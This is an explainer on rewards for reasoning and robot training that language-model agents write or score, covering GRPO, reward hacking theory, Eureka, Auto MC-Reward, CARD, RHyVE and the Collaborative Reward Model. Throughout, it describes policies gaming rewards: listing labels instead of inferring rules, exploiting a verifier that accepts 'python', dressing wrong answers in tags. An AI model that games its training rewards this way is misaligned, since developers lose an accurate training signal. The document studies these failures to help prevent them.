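# Rewards designed by several language-model agents for reasoning training: how they are built, gamed and checked

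## How a reward shapes a reasoning model, and where agents come in

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before giving a final answer. Developers make one mostly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many questions, some procedure gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. That single score has to reflect almost everything the developers want from the model, so flaws in the reward tend to cause flaws in the model.

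Designing a reward takes expert time, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write an exact one. Since about 2023, researchers have therefore given parts of the job to language models. A language model that writes reward code, criticises it or scores attempts is called an agent, and sharing the work among several agents is called multi-agent reward design. This can provide rewards for tasks that had none, with little expert time. But language models make mistakes, and a model trained by reinforcement learning often learns to exploit them.

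### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. A response, also called a rollout or completion, is one complete output from the policy for one question, including its written reasoning and final answer.

In each round of training, the training program draws a batch of questions. The policy writes several responses to each question, which differ because language models pick words partly at random. A reward function, which is any procedure that turns a response into a number, scores every response. The algorithm then compares the scores and adjusts the policy's parameters so that the words of higher-scoring responses become more probable and those of lower-scoring ones less probable. The updated policy then answers the next batch of questions.

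The usual way to do the comparison is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The older standard method trained a second network, often as large as the policy itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and uses the other responses to the same question as the yardstick. If a question has G responses with rewards r_1 to r_G, response i gets the advantage

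A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future, a negative one less likely.

If four responses receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this version of the formula; code that divides by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation gives ±0.87, with the same signs. Every token (roughly, every word) in a response receives that response's advantage, so when a response reaches the right answer through a bad argument, training reinforces the bad argument too.

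If all four rewards are 1, each equals the mean, so the top and bottom of the fraction are both zero. Implementations either add a tiny constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero, or skip the group. Either way, the policy learns nothing from the question. The same happens whenever all four rewards are equal, whether they are 0 or 0.7.

Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise, which matters a good deal when fallible models supply the scores. Rewards of 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.71 produce exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 1, so if the 0.01 difference is noise, it affects the policy as much as a real difference would. The division also amplifies rare successes. With one success in four responses, the successful response gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. With one success in 64, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*, the successful response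 gets about +7.9. This is very useful if the success is real, but a false positive, a wrong response that the reward function accepted, is reinforced just as strongly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, states that GRPO amplifies whatever gets accepted.

In *DeepSeekMath*, this stage of training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. The rewards in that run came from a learned model, but much of the later work on mathematics used a program instead.

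### Four sources of reward

A verifier is a program or model that decides whether a response meets a requirement. Rewards come from four main sources, which we can order by reward-model reliance, which is how much the reward depends on the judgement of learned models rather than on exact checks.

The exact program, at the low end, compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the policy's code against tests, with no learned model involved in the scoring. Training on such rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Programs that check mathematical answers mostly err by being too strict. For example, they may reject "0.5" when the answer key says "1/2". Gupta and Joshi report that when such checkers accept an answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but that on average they recognise only 86 to 93% of correct answers.

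A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one question. Each criterion is marked as met or not met, and the reward is computed from the weights. A language model usually does the marking, so the reward depends on that model's judgment. But the criteria are written down and the reward is calculated by arithmetic, so a person can see which points a response earned.

A judge is a general language model prompted to grade the response, and it alone decides the grade. Judges tend to err by accepting wrong answers, while answer-checking programs tend to err by rejecting correct ones. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Gupta and Joshi cite a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2% for a language-model verifier, compared with zero and 10.4% for a rule-based checker.

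The reward model sits at the top. It is a neural network that developers train, usually on human preferences. Annotators say which of two responses they like better, and the network learns to give the preferred one a higher score, so it infers even the standard of quality from data. Its output is a single number with no reasons attached. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists this opacity among the main limitations of reward models.

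This order is approximate. A rubric that a language model both wrote and graded may well involve more reliance on the model than a judge with a trusted reference answer. Low reliance also doesn't guarantee that a reward is safe from gaming. Pan and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to April 2025, rate the risk of gaming as low for rule-based rewards, but later evidence suggests it is higher.

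### Reward hacking

What the designers want is the true reward. What they train on is the proxy reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the difference for a question x and a response y as

Δ(x, y) = r*(x, y) − r̃(x, y)

with r* the true reward and r̃ the proxy. If Δ were zero everywhere there would be no problem. Reward hacking happens when training moves the policy towards responses that have a high proxy reward and a low true one, so that the proxy keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls.

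A policy can game a reward even when an exact program computes it without any learned model. In one inductive logic task, the policy must infer a general rule from labelled examples, and a program checks whether the response assigns the right label to each example. Policies trained on this reward learned to list the labels one by one instead of inferring the rule. For such a response, the proxy reward r̃ is 1 and the true reward r* is 0. Gupta and Joshi report that one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks, and that the two rewards diverged from about step 250 of training.

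Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, dates from the 1970s, but two papers from 2022 gave the idea its present form. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) supplied the first formal definition. A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. In the paper's example, a robot gets one point each for cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, but the proxy counts only the attic. A robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen scores 2 on the true reward and 0 on the proxy. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, the proxy rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1. Very few proxies are unhackable by this definition. If every possible randomised policy is allowed, the only ones are a constant, which teaches nothing, and a proxy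 that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

So nearly every usable reward is hackable in principle, and the practical question is how much training it can take. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this. Human labels were too expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for the truth, trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences, and optimised policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning it followed

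R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one (a standard measure of how far a probability distribution has moved), and α and β depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). Beyond that point more training makes the policy worse, although the proxy score may go on climbing. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the initial policy. In this experiment the penalty only had the effect of stopping earlier, though the authors warn that the result could be sensitive to the training settings.

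In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) considered the 2022 definition too strict to separate sensible proxies from silly ones. They instead require a proxy to correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of some starting policy, and they count it as hacking when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below that policy's level. For example, average traffic speed is a fair proxy for short commutes while people drive normally, but it can stop being one when a policy optimises for it. Under this definition, a run whose true reward climbs slightly and then stalls would not count as hacking, though a developer would surely want to know about it.

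Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, also account for the amount of data. The achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons behind the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Letting the policy move further helps only until K reaches about log M. After that, the amount of data limits the gain, and under this law, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to its fourth power.

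The kind of error also matters, perhaps more than the rate. In a comparison by Gupta and Joshi, a policy trained with rewards flipped at random on 40% of questions still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% with clean rewards. On a set of arithmetic tasks, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when the verifier wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python". The second error did more damage because a policy can learn to trigger it by writing "python", whereas it cannot learn to trigger random errors.

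According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), developers cannot detect reward hacking from the training record alone. Suppose the same verifier gives identical rewards in two worlds, but every accepted response is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. The updates and logs are then identical too, as is anything computed from them, so no monitor that reads only this record can tell the two worlds apart. A person who knows the subject can still detect hacking by reading the responses, because doing so adds outside information about correctness. The paper calls this an audit and argues that training needs some such information. In experiments, researchers can build it in from the start. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained policies on deliberately degraded verifiers while an exact verifier also scored every response, which makes the gap between the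 two scores visible at each step.

### Agents that write the reward, agents that are the reward

"Multi-agent reward design" covers two arrangements that have little in common beyond the name.

In one arrangement, agents write the reward function. They propose, criticise and revise code to produce a candidate reward, meaning a reward function that nobody has yet accepted for training. If the finished code is an exact program, training needs neither the agents nor a reward model, even though language models wrote every line. The agents' mistakes remain in the code, where people can inspect them. There may be many, since Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of coding tasks in which 61.9% of the repair tests that a language model wrote were defective and rejected the reference solution.

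In the other arrangement, agents score the responses throughout training, and their combined verdicts form the reward, so training relies heavily on their judgment. The Collaborative Reward Model of November 2025, a team of specialist scorers, is of this type. Several scorers can cancel out one another's errors only if they make different ones. If they all share a weakness, a policy that finds it can exploit it as if there were only one scorer. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were worth about two independent votes, and more sophisticated ways of combining their votes closed at most 11% of the gap to truly independent voting.

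Both arrangements differ from ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several policies train to act together and the problem is how to divide credit for what they achieve jointly. In reward design, the agents produce the reward used to train the policy. The distinction is slightly less clear when a scorer is trained alongside the policy, but the scorer's job is still to supply the policy's reward.

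### Testing a reward before training on it

A full training run is an expensive way to discover that a reward is bad. There are four cheaper checks:

- Does the code run: execute the candidate reward on sample responses and throw it out if it crashes or returns something unusable.
- Does it rank known responses correctly: score responses of known quality and count how often the worse of two comes out ahead, a frequency known as the selection error.
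- Does it resist deliberate attack: search on purpose for worthless responses that earn a high reward.
- Does a short trial run help: train a policy on the candidate for a limited number of steps and score the result with verifiers it never trained on, as *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends.

Passing one of these checks is weak evidence of passing the next. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that was far more accurate than its rival on fixed data but added only 0.8 points when used as the reward. They also describe a reward model for individual reasoning steps that withstood one family of attacks but was then exploited by a policy in training. Even the trial run can mislead if it is too short. On the logic task, a 200-step trial would have ended before the proxy and the true reward diverged.

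## Agents that write reward code for games and robots

Language models first wrote and criticised reward functions for simulated robots and games. In this setting, the policy is a neural network that controls a robot or game character, and it attempts a task instead of writing a response. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, including its observations and actions. The reward function runs at every step and reads simulator variables, such as the distance between a gripper and a drawer handle.

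Simulators usually make it easy to check success, such as whether a drawer is open. Engineers call a reward sparse if the policy receives it only for success. Such a reward is hard to learn from, because an untrained policy rarely succeeds by accident, and a long run of zeros gives the algorithm nothing to reinforce. So engineers usually write a dense reward, which also gives credit for progress towards success. Dense rewards speed up learning, but they also let a policy collect reward without ever finishing the task.

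### Eureka's loop

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses a single language model, GPT-4, to write dense rewards. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 candidate reward functions. A program trains a policy on each candidate that runs, then scores the policy with a fitness function F, the benchmark's measure of task success. The program keeps the candidate with the highest F and gives GPT-4 a text summary of its training, which lists F and each component of the reward at intervals. GPT-4 then writes 16 variations of that candidate. After five rounds, the search returns the best candidate found.

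The component values help GPT-4 find what went wrong, because F shows only that a reward failed. If the component for closing the gripper stays flat while the one for approaching the handle rises, the difference suggests which line of code to change.

Across 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of the tasks. But a single task could take up to 400 training runs, because each search covers 80 candidates and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task. The searches also relied on F, the benchmark's own program, rather than GPT-4 to judge the policies at every selection.

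Later systems have mostly changed how the search moves between candidates. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces Eureka's search, which always continues from the latest winner, with a tree search that can go back to earlier branches. On FrankaCabinet, a task in which a robot arm has to open a cabinet drawer, the tree search scored 0.35 when GPT-4o mini wrote 80 candidates for each method. Eureka scored 0.01 and the human-written reward scored 0.11. With the stronger GPT-4o, the tree search scored 0.79 and Eureka 0.52. The choice of language model thus mattered at least as much as the choice of search method. Every candidate still needed its own training run.

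### A designer, a critic and an analyser in Minecraft

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka with L2R, an earlier 2023 system that divided the reward writing between two models. One model described the desired motion in words and the other translated the description into calls to ready-made reward components, but neither checked the other's work. L2R performed about as well as Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but much worse on tasks with many joints to control.

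*Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, December 2023), built for the game Minecraft, was one of the first systems to add checking. It ran GPT-4 in three roles, each with its own prompt and information.

The Reward Designer writes the code. It receives the task description and basic facts about the game, such as block names and the field of view, but no advice on strategy. It also receives a list of the variables that the reward may read: the distance to the nearest visible block of each type, now and one step earlier, along with the player's health, inventory changes and past positions. The Designer must explain its reasoning in comments at the top of the code and then write two functions, one sparse and one dense. Only their signs count:

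R = sgn(sparse) × 1 + sgn(dense) × 0.1

The model therefore decides what to reward and punish, but not by how much. The fixed sizes keep the rewards in a sensible range, but they don't guarantee that success brings the largest total reward. Li and colleagues discounted later rewards by 1% per step, so a reward of +0.1 at every step, continued forever, adds up to 0.1 / 0.01 = 10, ten times the reward for success.

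The Reward Critic reads the code and comments before training. It checks whether the code does what the comments describe, meets the format requirements and fits the facts of the game. If not, it sends a written critique to the Designer, for up to three reviews. Li and colleagues give the example of a penalty for touching "magma" in a game where the block is called "lava". This code runs without an error but has no effect. If the code crashes during play, the error message goes straight to the Designer.

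The Trajectory Analyzer runs after training. It receives the success rate and the last 32 steps of ten failed attempts, with their actions, rewards, final inventory and nearby blocks. From these it infers why the attempts failed and suggests what the next reward should take into account. Only these written suggestions pass between it and the Designer, so the Analyzer doesn't need the details of the reward code and the Designer doesn't need to read raw trajectories.

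In the paper's main example, the player starts underground with an iron pickaxe and has to find diamonds. An early version of the reward code rewarded the player for moving. The policy learned to step back and forth, which earned the reward without exploring. The Analyzer identified this from the failed attempts, and the Designer rewrote the code to reward the player for reaching places it had not yet visited.

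In the next batch of failures, the player died in lava. The reward already penalised loss of health, but that had not been enough, so the Analyzer suggested a specific penalty for lava and the Designer penalised lava that stayed in view. The policy learned to look at the ceiling or floor, which avoided the penalty but also stopped any useful search for diamonds. In the following revision, the Designer restricted how far the player could tilt its view. The policy then learned to turn left or right, away from the lava, and carry on searching.

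The second exploit arose from a fix for an earlier failure. The Critic could hardly have prevented either exploit, since it reads code and never observes a trained policy. The Analyzer could catch them because they appeared within the last 32 steps of failed attempts. An attempt at this task can last 60,000 steps, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the Analyzer misses slow failures, such as circling around lava. The Analyzer also reads only failed attempts, so it would never receive an exploit that the simulator counts as a success.

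Training with different combinations of the roles shows how much each one contributes. The policy started from a network trained to imitate recorded play, which found diamonds in 38.9% of attempts. Reinforcement learning with the game's own sparse reward cut success to 0.5%, mostly because the player got stuck. With a reward from the Designer alone, success was 35.1%, still below the starting network. Adding the Critic, which reviews the reward code, raised it to 40.5%. Replacing the Critic with the Analyzer, which uses evidence from play, raised it to 43.1%, and the full system reached 45.2%.

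### Scoring recorded attempts before training

Auto MC-Reward needed a full training run to detect a bad revision. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents CARD, a system designed to avoid many of these runs. Its Coder is a language model that writes and revises the reward. Its Evaluator is an ordinary program that runs a set of tests without calling a language model.

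The first reward goes straight to training, provided the code runs. The Evaluator then reports how success and each reward component changed over time, along with details of the attempts that earned the most and the least. It also stores the attempts, which the simulator has labelled as successes or failures. When the Coder submits a revision, the Evaluator recalculates the rewards of the stored attempts under the new code. This takes no training. For an attempt τ with |τ| steps, it computes

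g(τ) = (1/|τ|) Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t)

where r(s_t, a_t) is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Sun and colleagues call a reward order-preserving if

min g(τ⁺) > max g(τ⁻)

where τ⁺ ranges over the successful attempts and τ⁻ over the failed ones. In words, the worst-scoring success must still score above the best-scoring failure. They divide by the number of steps because many simulators end an attempt as soon as it succeeds. Failed attempts then run longer and could pile up more reward simply by lasting.

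Requiring every successful attempt to score above every failed one would reject a reward for a single misplaced attempt, so CARD accepts a reward if successful attempts score above failed ones more than 80% of the time. It uses revisions that pass for training and returns the rest to the Coder, each with the percentage it achieved and two example attempts.

CARD matched or beat expert-written rewards on ten of twelve robot manipulation tasks. It used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with about 663,000 for Eureka, mostly because it wrote one candidate at a time instead of sixteen. A third round of revision improved results on two of the harder tasks, Door Unlock and Sweep Into, but made them considerably worse on two others.

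The trajectory test takes little compute and catches gross errors, but a bad reward can still pass it. A purely sparse reward, 1 for success and 0 otherwise, passes perfectly, yet policies struggle to learn from it. In the Door Unlock task, the first revision, which followed a training run, had no effect. The second followed a report that successful attempts should score higher than failed ones, and the Coder added a large bonus for completing the task. Success then rose sharply, so the bonus seems to have been useful. But a large enough bonus lifts every successful attempt above the failed ones whatever the rest of the code does, so passing the test is then very weak evidence that the rest is sound.

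The test also doesn't match training, because it compares average reward per step while the algorithm increases the total. Suppose a successful attempt takes 50 steps with an average reward of 0.8, and a failed one runs for 200 steps with an average of 0.5. The reward passes the test because 0.8 is more than 0.5. But ignoring the discount, the success earns 40 in total and the failure earns 100, so training would push the policy towards never finishing.

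The test's most important gap is that it covers only behaviour shown by earlier policies. If no stored attempt contains the back-and-forth movement from the Minecraft example, a reward that encourages it can still pass. The test also needs at least one success to compare with the failures, and hard tasks may not produce one in the first round.

### A council of analysers

Eureka needs a fitness function, and CARD needs the simulator to label successes. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, asked whether language models could also supply the measure of success. Their system, LEARN-Opt, starts from written descriptions of the robot and the goal, without source code or a user-supplied measure of success.

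The system writes and trains eight candidate rewards per round, then passes the resulting trajectories to three analysers. To build each analyser, a planner agent reasons about what good behaviour would look like and proposes a way to measure it. A coder agent turns the proposal into a Python function, tests it on sample data and writes a second function that ranks the candidates. Each analyser then votes for its top-ranked candidate, and the majority decides. The language models build the analysers only once, so later votes come from fixed code.

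Cardenoso and Caarls compared the council's choices with those of hand-defined measures on 150 sets of candidates. Agreement improved as they added analysers, up to about three, and fell when each analyser combined more measurements. But all three analysers come from the same model and the same description, so they may well share mistakes, as panels of judges do.

The main experiment ran the whole search ten times on each of five tasks. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, wrote the code. The table gives the results on four random seeds the search had not used. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the initial network.

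| Task and measure | Original reward | LEARN-Opt, average of ten searches | LEARN-Opt, best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Quadcopter: distance from goal (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Ant: forward speed (higher is better) | 7.04 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid: forward speed (higher is better) | 5.79 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
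| Franka-Cabinet: share of steps with drawer open (higher is better) | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

On average, LEARN-Opt's rewards did worse than the simulator's original reward on all five tasks, but the best of ten did better on four. Eureka's rewards also did worse than the original on average on every task, even though Eureka had the hand-defined measures to guide it. These results are much less favorable to Eureka than the 83% reported for it. The comparison used GPT-4.1 nano instead of GPT-4, but Cardenoso and Caarls considered the two comparable for generation tasks.

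Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users should run the search several times and keep the best result. But they identified the best result with the hand-defined measures that LEARN-Opt is supposed to make unnecessary, so a user without such measures could not do the same. When they gave the system those measures during the search, the average improved on four of the five tasks. For Ant it rose from 5.30 to 7.01, almost matching the original reward.

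The rewards also overfitted to one seed. The search trained every policy with seed 42, so it partly selected rewards that happened to do well with that seed. The best Franka-Cabinet reward kept the drawer open for 82% of steps under seed 42, but for only 52% under the new seeds.

### Short trials from a shared checkpoint

A full training run takes a lot of compute, and its result depends on chance as well as on the quality of the reward. *RHyVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, April 2026) addresses both problems by comparing rewards on copies of the same half-trained policy. It treats each generated reward as a hypothesis that may be useful at one stage of training and harmful at another.

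A checkpoint is a saved state of training. In RHyVE, the checkpoint z_t at step t contains the policy, the value network that estimates future reward, and the internal state of the training algorithm. The method makes one copy of z_t for each of K candidate rewards and trains each copy for L more updates under its own candidate. It then scores all the copies with the same measure of task success:

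J_t(k) = Eval(Train(z_t, r_k, L))

The candidate with the highest J_t wins at that checkpoint, and its lead over the runner-up is the margin. Every copy starts with the same skills and history, so differences in the starting point cannot explain the result. Scoring the copies by their own rewards would be useless, because each reward has its own scale and an easily gamed reward would produce the highest numbers.

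Training a copy of the model on each of K candidate rewards for L updates, at each of M checkpoints, adds O(MKL) updates. With four checkpoints, three candidates and 200 updates per copy, that is 2,400 updates, and repeating the trials to check their consistency multiplies the total. If one reward wins at every checkpoint, the method trains on that reward. If an early winner later gives way to a stable new one, it switches from the first to the second. If the results are unclear, it doesn't switch.

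#### When the ranking can be trusted

Wu and colleagues tested the trials on FrankaCabinet with three candidate rewards. They counted a ranking as reliable if the same reward won at least 75% of repeated trials and the 95% lower confidence bound on the margin was above 0.01. In the table, A, B and C are the three rewards, each percentage is the share of repeated trials won by the most frequent winner, and reliable rankings are in bold.

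| Checkpoint | 50 updates | 100 updates | 200 updates | 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 500 | A, 75% | A, 50% | A, 50% | A, 50% |
| Step 1,000 | B, 100% | C, 50% | **C, 100%** | **C, 100%** |
| Step 1,500 | **B, 75%** | **B, 100%** | C, 50% | **C, 100%** |
| Step 2,000 | B, 50% | B, 50% | C, 50% | C, 100% |

At step 500, no trial length gave a reliable ranking because the policy was too weak to reach the situations in which the rewards differ. With the shortest trials, the average margin was 0.00017. The paper's central finding is that a trial on a weak policy can rank one reward first without showing that it is better. This applies to any method that tests a reward with a short run.

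At step 1,500, B ranked first in every trial of 100 updates and C ranked first in every trial of 400 updates, and both rankings met the criterion. Agreement among repeated trials therefore shows that a result is repeatable at that length, but longer training may still reverse it. No ranking was reliable at step 2,000, when the policy had trained for longest, so reliability does not simply increase as the policy improves.

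#### What switching achieved

In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues used rewards written by people, including a dense reward for getting started and another that followed the task more closely. They compared training directly on the task reward with a warm-up of 50 epochs on the dense reward followed by an immediate switch to the task reward. Averaged over eight seeds, the warm-up raised the peak success score during training from 0.215 to 0.389 and the final score from 0.022 to 0.163.

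Results varied a lot between seeds. The warm-up schedule reached a higher peak than direct training on five seeds and a lower one on three, and a paired test gave p = 0.305, so chance could easily explain the difference in peaks. Extra computation also explains part of it. When direct training received as many additional updates as the trials would have used, its peak rose to 0.339. Its final score stayed at 0.019, so the warm-up schedule's advantage at the end of training is more convincing, although its score had by then fallen by more than half from its peak.

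Some of the paper's numbers are hard to reconcile. In a separate comparison of ways to switch rewards, an immediate switch at epoch 50 peaked at only 0.185, although it apparently followed the same schedule and also used eight seeds. If epochs and checkpoint steps use the same unit, the switch also came long before step 1,000, when the trials could first rank the rewards reliably. The experiment therefore supports changing rewards during training more than it supports using the trials to choose when.

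Rewards written by language models gave mixed results. Wu and colleagues made two sets of them for FrankaCabinet. The warm-up raised the peak from 0.211 to 0.639 with the minimally filtered set and from 0.145 to 0.207 with the lightly curated set. They also tested whether the method could choose a schedule by itself, using three seeds to choose and five others to test. It chose the warm-up for the minimally filtered set, which then peaked at 0.800. It chose direct training for the curated set, although the warm-up had the better average over all eight seeds. The paper gives two different scores for that choice, 0.125 and 0.298.

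Making decisions about the reward more often did not help. Three rules that could change the reward in response to recent trials peaked between 0.051 and 0.113, well below direct training. Some never switched rewards, and others switched too late or to the wrong one.

The trials also became slower and less reliable with more candidates. On FrankaCabinet, they always identified the best of three or five candidates. With ten, they did so only half the time, and the time spent on trials rose from about 29 minutes to 98. On a block-stacking task, every method failed almost completely, so the trials gave no basis for ranking the candidates. A search like Eureka's, with 16 candidates per round, would need a faster way to filter them before running such trials.

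### From simulators to reasoning

Mathematics problems with answer keys are the closest match to these simulated tasks, because a program can label each response right or wrong, much as a simulator can check whether the drawer is open. CARD's test therefore applies almost unchanged. It would score stored correct and incorrect responses under a candidate reward and check that the correct ones score higher. Short trials can also be used, and one system for mathematics already screens candidate rewards with 500-step training runs. RHyVE's results suggest starting such trials from a model that answers at least some of the questions correctly, and repeating them at more than one length.

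Eureka could test 80 candidate rewards per search because its policies were small and a graphics processor can simulate thousands of robots at once. Most researchers can't train 80 copies of a language model with billions of parameters, so tests that need little compute and run before training matter more for reasoning than they did for robots.

The bigger difference is that reward code can read the state of a game as variables, but it has no variable for whether a step in a written argument is valid. In Minecraft, for example, the Designer can write a line of code about the distance to the nearest lava. In a written argument, code can read the final answer, the length and the format, but a policy can learn to imitate any of these without reasoning better. A dense reward for the quality of reasoning therefore usually needs a learned model to judge the text, which introduces errors that exact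 code avoids.

A simulator's success test may measure only part of what the designers want. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) instructed a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a goal while maintaining contact. Trained with a reward from Eureka, the humanoid threw the package, and the simulator counted this as a success because the package had reached the goal. Their system shows videos of the attempts to a vision-language model, which scores each part of the instruction and describes what went wrong. On four humanoid tasks, this system scored higher than Eureka on agreement with the instructions (0.70 against 0.47) but had a lower success rate (0.42 against 0.52).

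Lee and colleagues needed another language model, GPT-4.1, to measure that agreement by grading the videos. The simulator could check where the package ended up, but only a judge could tell whether the humanoid had pushed it there properly. Similarly, in reasoning tasks, a program can check the answer but mostly cannot check the argument behind it.

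## A team of specialist scorers: the Collaborative Reward Model

*Multi-Agent Collaborative Reward Design for Enhancing Reasoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes the Collaborative Reward Model (CRM), also called the Multi-Agent Reward Model (MARM). To reward more than a correct final answer, CRM adds the result of an exact answer check to the scores from several other scorers.

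The Collaborative Reward Model (CRM) is meant to address two problems with using a single reward model. First, people want several things from a response, such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety, and a single score doesn't show how the model traded one against another. Second, when the score is wrong, nobody can see why, which makes reward hacking hard to diagnose. CRM gives each scorer its own task, and a central aggregator merges the scores into the one number that the training algorithm needs.

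### Four roles and two overall scores

The team has four agents:

- The Data Analyzer tracks statistics of the rewards during training, to catch instability or collapse, and detects repetitive text.
- The Data Optimizer scores how efficient and varied the responses are, and penalises redundant reasoning.
- The Quality Assessor judges the accuracy, factual consistency and logic of the intermediate steps.
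- The Data Synthesizer adds altered examples and outside knowledge to the training signal.

Of these, only the Quality Assessor is a judge in the usual sense. The Data Synthesizer mainly supplies training material, and much of the Data Analyzer's work concerns the whole run rather than any one response.

Two further scorers rate each response overall. A ranker gives a preference score, and an embedding model measures how close the response is in meaning to a reference response. Yang and colleagues describe the agents as language models but don't give the prompts or name the models behind the four roles. They specify the design concretely only in the formula for the reward.

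### The weighted sum

The collaborative reward is

R = αR_acc + βR_sim + γR_fmt + δR_step − ηR_rep

where each R on the right is one score and the Greek letters are weights that the designers choose.

| Term | What raises it | How CRM computes it |
|---|---|---|
| R_acc (accuracy) | A final answer equivalent to the answer key | A program compares the two as mathematical expressions |
| R_sim (similarity) | A response close in meaning to the reference | A small neural network, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns each text into a vector; the score is the cosine of the angle between them |
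| R_fmt (format) | Reasoning and answer inside the required tags | A check for the tags |
| R_step (steps) | An organised explanation in several steps | Not specified |
| R_rep (repetition, subtracted) | Repeated phrases and loops | A count of repeated word sequences |

The accuracy, format and repetition terms are exact checks, although math-verify, one of the libraries used to check accuracy, accepts some wrong answers. A learned model scores similarity. The steps term could be an exact check or a learned score, since a program can count phrases like "Step 1" and a judge can assess whether the steps make sense.

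So the formula relies on learned models much less than the description of the team suggests. At least three of its five terms need no model, and the only model that Yang and colleagues name is a small text encoder. The parts that would increase the reliance are outside the formula. The ranker appears in an earlier equation but not in this one, and the Quality Assessor has no term of its own. The aggregator then combines R with a second group of "enhanced" rewards, which include the correctness of individual steps and agreement among the agents:

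r_t = F(R, R_enhanced)

Here r_t is the reward at step t. Yang and colleagues describe F only as a non-linear function that balances format, accuracy and repetition. Without knowing the exact form of F and the weights, readers can't work out how much the models' judgments affect the final reward.

A policy can still game the exact checks for format and repetition, which measure only the appearance of a response. A solution that follows the reference closely but has an error in the last line can also receive a high similarity score despite its wrong answer, because it is still very close to the reference in meaning.

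### How a wrong answer can win

The actual weights are unknown, so this example uses invented ones. Let α be 1 and every other weight 0.5, and suppose the policy writes two responses to the same question.

| Response | Accuracy | Similarity | Format | Steps | Repetition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, but without tags or clear steps | 1 × 1 | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Wrong, with tags and clear steps | 0 | 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.5 × 1 | 0.5 × 1 | 0 | 1.45 |

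The wrong response scores higher, even though accuracy has twice the weight of any other term. The correct response would score higher only if α + 0.30 > 1.45, so α must be above 1.15.

That value is large enough only for this pair. For every correct response to score higher than every wrong one, α must exceed the largest combined lead a wrong response can have on the other terms. If those terms range from 0 to 1, that lead is β + γ + δ + η, which is 2 with these weights. A cosine can in principle fall to −1, which would raise the requirement to 2.5.

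When all the responses to a question are wrong, even a very large α has no effect, because it multiplies zero for every response. Suppose one of four wrong responses scores 1.45, as above, and the other three have no tags or steps and a similarity of 0.6, so they score 0.30 each. GRPO gives the well-presented wrong response an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58, the same as if it were the only correct response of the four under an accuracy-only reward. If a policy is right 20% of the time on every question, about 41% of groups of four contain no correct response.

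Some of this may be useful early in training, since a grader that looks for the answer inside the tags can't find it until the policy learns to use them. But training also reinforces everything else in the response, including the mistake. A designer could award the other terms only when the answer is correct, but the policy would then learn nothing from questions it always gets wrong.

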